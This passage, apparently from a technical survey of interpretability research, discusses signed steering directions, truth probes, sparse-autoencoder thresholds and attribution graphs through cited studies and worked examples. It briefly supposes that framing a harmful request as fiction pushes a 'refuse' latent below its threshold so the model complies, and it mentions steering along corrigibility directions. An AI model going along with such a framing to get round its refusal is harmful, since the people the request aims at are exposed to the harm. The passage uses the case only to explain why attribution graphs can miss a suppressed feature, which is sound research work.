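The audit and the interventions are compatible because they test different things. The latent in the court and beetle example gets a perfect score because each push undoes the other, but a judge would correctly call its two sides unrelated. A direction can work as a two-way control as long as the rest of the network responds to it roughly linearly. For both ends to be nameable, the texts at each end must also share a property, and the two properties must contrast. Wieciech and colleagues come to a similar view. Their training objective pairs the features that are most anticorrelated in the data, and a human reader would only occasionally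 consider these opposites.

### Steering with negative coefficients

Steering with a negative coefficient pushes activations backwards along a direction. Positive and negative steering often don't work equally well, which suggests that the two ends of a direction may not be equally meaningful.

Izawa and colleagues steered two models along directions for six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. Pushing towards a trait made the text incoherent at smaller coefficients, and more abruptly, than pushing away from it. This fits a direction with the trait at one end and ordinary behaviour at the other, since suppressing the trait moves the model towards text it often produces anyway. Despite this incoherence, scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most half a percentage point for every persona except hallucination.

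Directions built from autoencoder latents have a different asymmetry. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) combines latents to add with latents to subtract. For a vector meant to produce praise, the added latents included encouragement, and the subtracted latents included negative descriptions and crime terms. When the vector added few latents, subtracting more made steering worse. The paper attributes this to praise clustering around a few kinds of content, while text without praise can be about almost anything. Subtracting such a wide range of content may remove patterns the model needs for ordinary writing.

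In that case the negative side covers miscellaneous inputs that lack the feature. There is even less reason to expect an opposite for one-sided latents, because their training doesn't determine what the reverse of a decoder direction should mean. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method that has a model describe decoder directions in words, reversed some of them. The description "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". These examples were selected, but in both the reversed direction stayed close to the original subject.

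The sign still affects the model's behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that small pushes along some directions slightly improved Gemma 2 2B's MMLU scores. When the paper reversed the directions, these gains disappeared or became losses, so not just any small disturbance would have produced them.

Unequal results can also come from the model's starting point. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) trained a model with a control signal for sentiment, which worked 98% of the time in the positive direction and 88% in the negative. With the signal at zero, the model gave "Good" a probability of 91.4% and "Bad" 3.3%. The log-odds of "Good" against "Bad" were therefore ln(91.4/3.3) ≈ 3.3.

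A perfectly symmetric direction might change these log-odds by 4 either way. Considering only the two words, the probability of "Good" starts at 97%. The positive push raises it to almost 100%, a barely noticeable change, while the negative push lowers it to about 34%. If the push changed the log-odds by only 2, "Good" would remain the more likely word in both directions, and the negative side might seem not to work. Comparing changes in log-odds avoids this problem. The experiment is weak evidence for a natural sentiment axis, because the control signal was created by training, not found as a direction in an existing model.

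### Directions that steer in reverse

Even when a positive value along a direction indicates that a concept is present, adding the direction can suppress the concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in individual attention heads of three models. Many of the directions separated examples with a concept from examples without it very well, but some of these suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted.

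For one direction in Qwen 2.5 14B, a randomly chosen example of wealth-seeking had a higher projection than a randomly chosen other example 97% of the time. But as the steering coefficient increased, wealth-seeking answers became steadily less likely, with a rank correlation of −1. Both ends of the direction are therefore usable, but the positive end, which indicates wealth-seeking in detection, reduces it in steering.

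Torop and colleagues traced this effect through later attention heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary steering vector raised the projections in those heads, while adding an inverted one lowered them, as if the concept were absent. This pattern separated 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones fairly well, and its sign alone was enough to classify 81% of them correctly. In a standard method that steers many heads at once, reversing the steering in heads with a negative pattern improved results in 27 of 30 tests.

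They don't offer this pattern as an explanation of the inversion. One possible cause is that some heads counteract what they detect. An air conditioner blows cold air when a room is warm, so cold air is a good sign of warmth, but adding more of it cools the room. The 90 vectors don't show how common inversion is, because Torop and colleagues picked the strongest cases. The improvement in the 27 tests is better evidence that inversion is more than a curiosity, because that method chose its heads only by how well they detected the concept.

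Other studies found reversed effects. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), difference-in-means vectors had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed such vectors using seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences between training examples pointed in similar directions and when examples with and without the behaviour were further apart. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not be a meaningful axis for any particular input.

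A behaviour can have two ends even if steering along one direction can't control it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Adding multiples of a difference in means gave them no reliable control. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between the coefficient and the intended effect was −0.12. Their alternative multiplies distances from a fixed point μ:

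new x = μ + β²(part of x − μ inside a subspace) + β(the rest)

Here the subspace has 100 or 150 dimensions, found from differences between sycophantic and honest examples. Values of β above 1 made answers more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Replacing any direction r in the subspace with −r doesn't change the formula's output, because the two minus signs cancel in (r·x)r. Chen and colleagues make no claim about why the method works. The result shows that behaviour can be steered both ways without deciding which end of a direction is positive, so two-way control alone isn't evidence of a single signed axis.

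### Truth and falsehood

Models don't seem to represent truth along a single line, even though truth is one of the best candidates for real opposition, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with a separate direction for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

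A probe trained on only one kind of statement can miss an opposition that the model represents. Suppose true affirmative statements lie at (1, 1), false affirmative ones at (−1, −1), true negated ones at (1, −1) and false negated ones at (−1, 1). A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn the direction (1, 1), on which all negated statements, true or false, have a projection of zero. Yet the first coordinate is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

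Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether the directions for true and false are opposites. They trained separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that were neither, using 16 models and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites. Their *effective rank* was 1.93, where 1 would mean that they lay on one line and 2 that they were perpendicular. However, this measure changes slowly near 2, so the directions could still be partly opposed. With the usual entropy-based formula, two directions of equal length at an angle of 120 degrees also have an effective rank of 1.93.

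The "neither" statements may have made the true and false directions less opposed. They used invented names, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate, so both the "true" and the "false" probe had to distinguish real names from invented ones. Suppose one coordinate represents truth and another familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). Subtracting the mean of the other two groups gives (1.5, 1) for the true direction and (−1.5, 1) for the false one. Their cosine similarity is only −0.38, although true and false statements are exact opposites along the truth coordinate. The probe result is good evidence against representing every statement on one line from false to true, but it doesn't rule out a truth axis within a larger space.

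Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models both ways along the "true" direction. After an unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in", they measured how each push changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The effect of reversing the push differed between correct and random endings by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a direction computed as an ordinary difference in means.

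These effects show that the model uses the direction and that the sign matters, but not that the negative push made the model favour false endings. The measure is the absolute difference between the results of the two pushes, so it could be as high when one push makes correct endings more likely and the other does nothing as when the two have equal and opposite effects. Separate results for each push, including the change in probability for a specific false ending such as "Estonia", would show whether the negative push makes the model favour false endings or only weakens its preference for true ones.

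## Whether a threshold marks a real boundary between absent and present

Training sets a latent's threshold to balance reconstruction error against sparsity, so nothing else in the network necessarily changes there. The threshold would mark a real boundary if few tokens had projections near it, if the concept appeared in texts just above it but not in texts just below, or if the rest of the model responded differently on its two sides. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, the model's response might change sharply at the threshold even though projections are distributed smoothly around it.

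### Gaps in the distribution of projections

Suppose the projections of tokens without a concept vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of tokens with it vary around 3 with the same standard deviation. A random token with the concept then has a higher projection than a random token without it 98% of the time, so most researchers would call this a good direction. Among 10,000 tokens, of which 100 have the concept, two thresholds give these errors:

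| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Share of tokens above it that have the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 661 | 7 | 12% |
| 2.5 | 61 | 31 | 53% |

No threshold avoids both false positives and misses. If the averages were 6 apart instead of 3, a threshold halfway between them would produce about 13 false positives and almost no misses.

A histogram of these 10,000 projections would not show a gap, or even a dip. Two bell curves of equal size and width produce a dip between them when their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. If one curve contains only 1% of the tokens, the averages have to be about 4.1 standard deviations apart. Projections onto the same direction can therefore form two clear humps in a balanced dataset and a single hump with a long tail in ordinary text. Rare firing isn't evidence of a gap, because signed latents with wide dead zones fire only at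 extreme scores, and a single bell curve also contains extreme scores.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared latents with neurons in the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They identified the latents and neurons associated with facts about five relations, such as official languages and employers. They then ran the models on sets of 2,591 facts, with the share from the five relations rising from 0% to 100%. The latents' activations formed well-separated distributions that moved up as the share rose, while the neurons' distributions overlapped and were above zero even when no facts came from the five relations.

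This is good evidence that the latents are more selective than the neurons, but weak evidence of a gap at their thresholds. The latents came from JumpReLU autoencoders, which never output a value between zero and the threshold, so their outputs always have a gap there. Only the pre-activations could show whether values rarely fall in that range. The reported separation, a Cohen's d above 0.8, is also compatible with a lot of overlap. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. If it were exactly 0.8 and both groups followed bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would put about a third of each group on the wrong side.

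AUC, a common measure in studies of probes, has a similar limitation. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used it to compare classifiers on 113 datasets. AUC suits such comparisons because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it gives no information about where presence begins. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve and the concept appears in 1% of tokens, an AUC of 0.997 is possible without any dip between the groups in the combined distribution.

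### Descriptions at weak and strong activation

Arabic script is convenient for testing whether meaning changes at a threshold, because a computer can tell from a character's code whether it belongs to the script. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic studied a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. It made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those on which its value was above 5.

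Even weak activation was evidence of Arabic script, since 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active were in that script, about 190 times the base rate. But the other 75% were not, and the latent did not fire on some Arabic-script tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fired. The latent's threshold therefore did not match the boundary of Arabic script, even though that boundary is sharp.

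*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did a similar check on four latents from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For about 1,000 activations of each latent, another model rated how well the latent's description matched the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clearly identifies the text). The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

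*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, noted that the rating at the latent's median activation was "irrelevant". It estimated from the published graph that the description fitted less than a tenth of the latent's activations. It also considered using a latent for code errors as an alarm. Triggering the alarm whenever the latent was active would produce too many false positives, and a higher threshold would miss some errors.

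Templeton and colleagues suggested several reasons for the poor fit at weak activations. The model may use the strength of a feature to represent its confidence, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. In either case, weak activations are meaningful and the feature's description is too narrow. They may instead be interference from other features or a flaw in the autoencoder, in which case a higher threshold should remove them. Setting small values to zero made the latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error, so at least some of the weak activations were probably noise.

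More recent tests don't need a description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an *intruder test* on TopK autoencoders trained on the small language model SmolLM2 135M:

1. Sort a latent's activations by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles.
2. Take four texts from one decile and one text on which the latent is inactive.
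3. Highlight the tokens on which the latent fired, and highlight random tokens in the fifth text.
4. Ask a person or a language model to find the fifth text.

Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weak ones, but clearly above chance even there. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile.

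In a second version, the latent was active in all five texts, but one text came from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent only indicated that one concept was present, all active texts should look alike, and the judge could only guess which was the odd one out. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents either are not binary or have more than one meaning.

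The latents didn't behave like simple scales of intensity either. With four weakly activating texts and one strongly activating text, the judge's accuracy was about 13%, which is below chance. The weak texts are probably so varied that the strong one looks typical of the group, so the judge picks a weak one instead.

The intruder test shows that weakly activating texts have something in common, but the intruder could have a pre-activation far below the cutoff. Testing whether meaning changes at the cutoff would require comparing texts with pre-activations just above it to texts with pre-activations just below it. If a judge couldn't tell the two groups apart, the cutoff would be dividing similar texts.

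It can be hard to find texts where a dense latent's feature is absent. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder test to a model that predicts protein structure, using stretches of 33 amino acids instead of texts. The judge's overall accuracy was 34%. In 5.8% of trials, the latent was also active somewhere in the intruder, mostly for dense latents. For one latent, this happened in 22 of 24 trials.

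Some evaluations don't depend on a threshold. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that match a latent's description and five neutral ones. The description passes if the latent's highest value in each text is greater, on average, for the matching texts. A latent with averages of 3.1 and 3.0 would pass, even if it were active in all ten texts. Passing therefore supports a description of what raises the latent's value, but not a claim that the concept is present whenever the latent is active.

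A latent can also be inactive on text that fits its description. Anthropic reported in August 2024 that latents often fired on one prompt but not on another that seemed to match equally well. For example, a "flower" latent might respond to one kind of flower and not another. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The latent's inactivity was therefore evidence only that the English phrase was missing, and the text could still mention a living room.

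### Latents reduced to on or off

If each threshold marked a real boundary, replacing every latent's value with 1 for active and 0 for inactive should lose little information. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained autoencoders with this restriction to stop latents from carrying uninterpretable information in how strongly they activate. The binary latents were easier to interpret, but reconstruction error rose.

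The restriction also produced more latents that fired very often and were hard to interpret. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted the scores for how often latents fire, ordinary latents did slightly better than binary ones. Binary values may therefore have moved the uninterpretable information into other latents instead of removing it. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in reconstruction loss between its own binary design and the baselines. Its training objective also discourages latents that fire very often, so the drawbacks of binary values seem to depend on how the autoencoder is trained.

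Results for classification also conflict. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) combined each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text and then reduced the result to on or off. Classifiers trained on the full set of these binary latents did better than probes on the model's hidden states and better than word counts. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token's activations and found that binary latents didn't significantly help. They also point out that the first paper's classifiers used every token, while the hidden-state probes in the comparison used only one. In their own tests, a stronger baseline that used every token removed more than half of the apparent advantage of combining latents across tokens.

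Even if binary latents classified well, that would be weak evidence that each threshold is a natural boundary. Suppose three latents respond to the same quantity, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3. Their on/off pattern distinguishes four levels of the quantity, even if nothing special happens at 1, 2 or 3. A large autoencoder could preserve a lot of graded information this way, as the overlapping features for character counts do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A better test would be to move one latent's threshold and measure accuracy on many tasks. If accuracy were highest at the learned threshold on many of them, that would suggest a boundary there.

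Bolik and colleagues tested whether the overlap between sets of active latents matches human judgements of typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the latents active on "bird" might overlap more with those active on "robin" than with those active on "penguin". For most categories, the rank correlation between this overlap and human ratings was close to zero. This may be partly because the overlap measure ignores how strongly each latent is active, but that can't be the whole explanation, because comparing the full activation vectors also failed to reproduce the ratings reliably.

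### Setting a probe's threshold from a false positive rate

A probe's user can choose a threshold by deciding what false alarm rate to accept. The usual procedure is to score many examples without the concept and set the threshold so that only that share of them score above it. With 1,000 such examples and an accepted rate of 1%, the threshold lies between the 10th and 11th highest scores. At 0.1%, it lies between the two highest, so a single unusual text can move it a long way.

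In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens, this procedure gives very different thresholds for the same probe:

| Accepted false positive rate | Threshold | False alarms | Concept tokens found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 495 | 91 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 99 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 10 | 46 |

The threshold can also follow directly from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let π be the share of tokens with the concept, C₁ the cost of a false alarm and C₂ the cost of a miss. Flagging a token is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. For the two bell curves in the example, this is true when the projection exceeds

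1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − π)C₁ / (πC₂)]

The threshold can change even when the network does not. With π = 0.01, it is 3.03 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 2.26 if a miss is 10 times as bad, and 1.5 if a miss is 99 times as bad. A probe trained on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept would also have its boundary at 1.5, because its bias reflects the balance of the training set.

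The false positive rate also depends on the test data. Suppose a user sets the threshold at 2.33 on news articles and then applies the probe to computer code, where the projections of tokens without the concept average 0.5 instead of 0. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. The rate depends on the unit of text as well. If a monitor flags a passage whenever any token exceeds the threshold, a 1% rate per token becomes a 63% rate for passages of 100 tokens, if errors are independent. A threshold of this kind can be a sensible basis for a decision, but it doesn't show where a concept begins in the model.

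### How the rest of the model responds

The most direct test is to move an activation vector along a feature's direction in small steps and record the model's output. If the model treats the feature as simply absent or present, the output should stay nearly flat, change over a short distance and then flatten again. If the feature's strength matters throughout, the output should change steadily. In most language models, the output probabilities are continuous functions of the activation vectors, so they cannot jump. Models that send each token to a few selected subnetworks are an exception. A JumpReLU latent jumps at its threshold, so replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction can introduce a jump that the model doesn't have.

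Networks can still approximate a jump. Let p be the projection onto the direction, and suppose two later neurons together compute

10 × [ReLU(p − 3) − ReLU(p − 3.1)]

This is 0 when p is below 3 and 1 when p is above 3.1, so the network has something very close to an on/off boundary at 3. But each neuron in a later layer has its own bias, and different neurons can respond to the same direction from different starting points:

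| Projection | Latent with a JumpReLU threshold of 2 | Neuron computing ReLU(p − 1) | Neuron computing ReLU(p − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At a projection of 1.5, the latent is inactive, although one neuron already responds to the feature. At 2.5, the latent is active, but the other neuron still doesn't respond. The usual training objective for an autoencoder doesn't measure how later layers respond, so the latent's threshold need not match theirs. If many neurons start responding at different projections, their combined response may have no clear boundary.

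The choice of output measure can create a false boundary. Suppose the log-odds of a word start at −6 and rise by 2 with each step along the direction. After zero to six steps, the word's probability is 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The probability seems to stay flat, jump and then flatten again, although every step changes the log-odds by the same amount. The effect is stronger if researchers record only the most likely word, which changes once.

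Generated text is hard to use as evidence of whether a threshold marks a real boundary. Anthropic took a latent that fired on "Jordan" in texts about Michael Jordan and inserted its decoder direction in place of the X in "The meaning of the word X is". At a scale of 10, the 18-layer model defined X as "to go". At 60 it described someone very powerful, and at 410 it described the greatest of all time. The output depended on strength as well as direction, and it changed more than once. But three samples of text can't show whether the underlying probabilities changed gradually or abruptly, or whether any change coincided with the latent's threshold.

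The one-layer transformer with the Arabic script latent gives cleaner evidence. Setting the latent to zero made Arabic tokens harder to predict both where it had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active. The effect was larger where the latent was stronger, which fits a graded response. However, a latent's effect on next-token scores in a one-layer model is nearly linear by design, so the result is weak evidence about deeper networks, where later neurons can impose their own thresholds.

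Steering experiments usually test values far above the threshold. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its highest natural value, after which Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not whether weak activations near the threshold do. Researchers could test the threshold by moving a token's projection from just below it to just above it and comparing the effect with that of an equal move elsewhere on the scale. Similar effects would suggest that the threshold has no special role in the model.

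### Features missing from attribution graphs

The position of a threshold matters in practice when researchers use latents to explain a model's answer. An *attribution graph* shows how the latents active on a prompt influence each other and the output. These latents often come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. One latent's influence on another is roughly the first latent's value multiplied by a connection strength. An inactive latent has a value of zero, so it has no influence on other latents or the output and does not appear in the graph.

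Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and a connection strength of 0.8 to some later latent. On one prompt its pre-activation is 1.05, so the graph shows an influence of 0.84. On a similar prompt it is 0.95, and the graph shows no influence. If the pre-activations are accurate, the feature's real influence on the second prompt is about 0.76. Graphs that include the reconstruction error can account for this amount, but only as part of an unlabelled remainder. A reader comparing the two graphs might conclude that the feature mattered only on the first prompt, although it was less than 10% weaker on the second.

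The problem is more serious when the absence of a feature explains the answer. Suppose a harmful request gives a "refuse" latent a pre-activation of 3. Presenting the request as fiction activates other features that lower the pre-activation to 0.5, which is below the threshold, and the model complies. The graph for the fictional version omits the "refuse" latent, so it doesn't show what suppressed it. To find the cause, a researcher would have to compare this graph with the one for the original request, or also trace influences on selected inactive latents.

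Small changes in a prompt can switch off many latents. When Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns in Gemma 3 270M, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents usually switched off, and the share rose with each added adjective. In the middle layers, about 60% of the latents that switched off could still be detected at an earlier layer. About 80% of such latents had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and only a few were strongly negative. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the on/off view "masks a more graded picture".

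For JumpReLU latents, a pre-activation counted as near zero if its distance from zero was no greater than the threshold. With a threshold of 1, both 0.95 and −0.95 qualify, though only 0.95 is just below the threshold. The result therefore shows that adjectives rarely give these latents strongly negative pre-activations, but not how often their pre-activations fell just below the threshold.

### Presence as a matter of degree

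On the graded view, a feature is present to some degree, and a cutoff is only a convention for reporting it, like calling a temperature above 38 °C a fever. The rising share of Arabic tokens and the varied meanings of weak activations fit this view well. So do features that depend on accumulating evidence. In the same one-layer transformer, a latent for DNA sequences sometimes failed to fire on the first few letters of a sequence, where a few capital letters were only weak evidence that the text was DNA.

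If the degree represents evidence, researchers can report it as a probability. In the example of two bell curves, with the concept in 1% of tokens, the probability that the concept is present is 1% at a projection of 1.5, 17% at 2.5, 48% at 3 and 95% at 4. These probabilities distinguish a projection of 3 from one of 4, whereas an on/off report with a threshold of 2.5 marks both as present. But they depend on how common the concept is, so researchers would have to recalculate them for texts in which it is more or less common.

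Small values are a problem for the graded view. Because of interference, a token about beetles may have a slightly positive projection onto a Golden Gate Bridge direction, but it would be wrong to say that the bridge is slightly present. Most concepts are absent from most tokens, even if no single projection value separates absence from presence. A cutoff that removes mostly interference therefore reflects a real difference, although several cutoffs might do this about equally well.

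In a discussion below *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, its author suggested hiding every activation below about half of a latent's maximum. The remaining activations would be easier to interpret. Another participant had already pointed out that weak activations still contribute to the model's predictions, though less than strong ones. A cutoff that works well for describing a latent can therefore be too high for explaining what the model computes.
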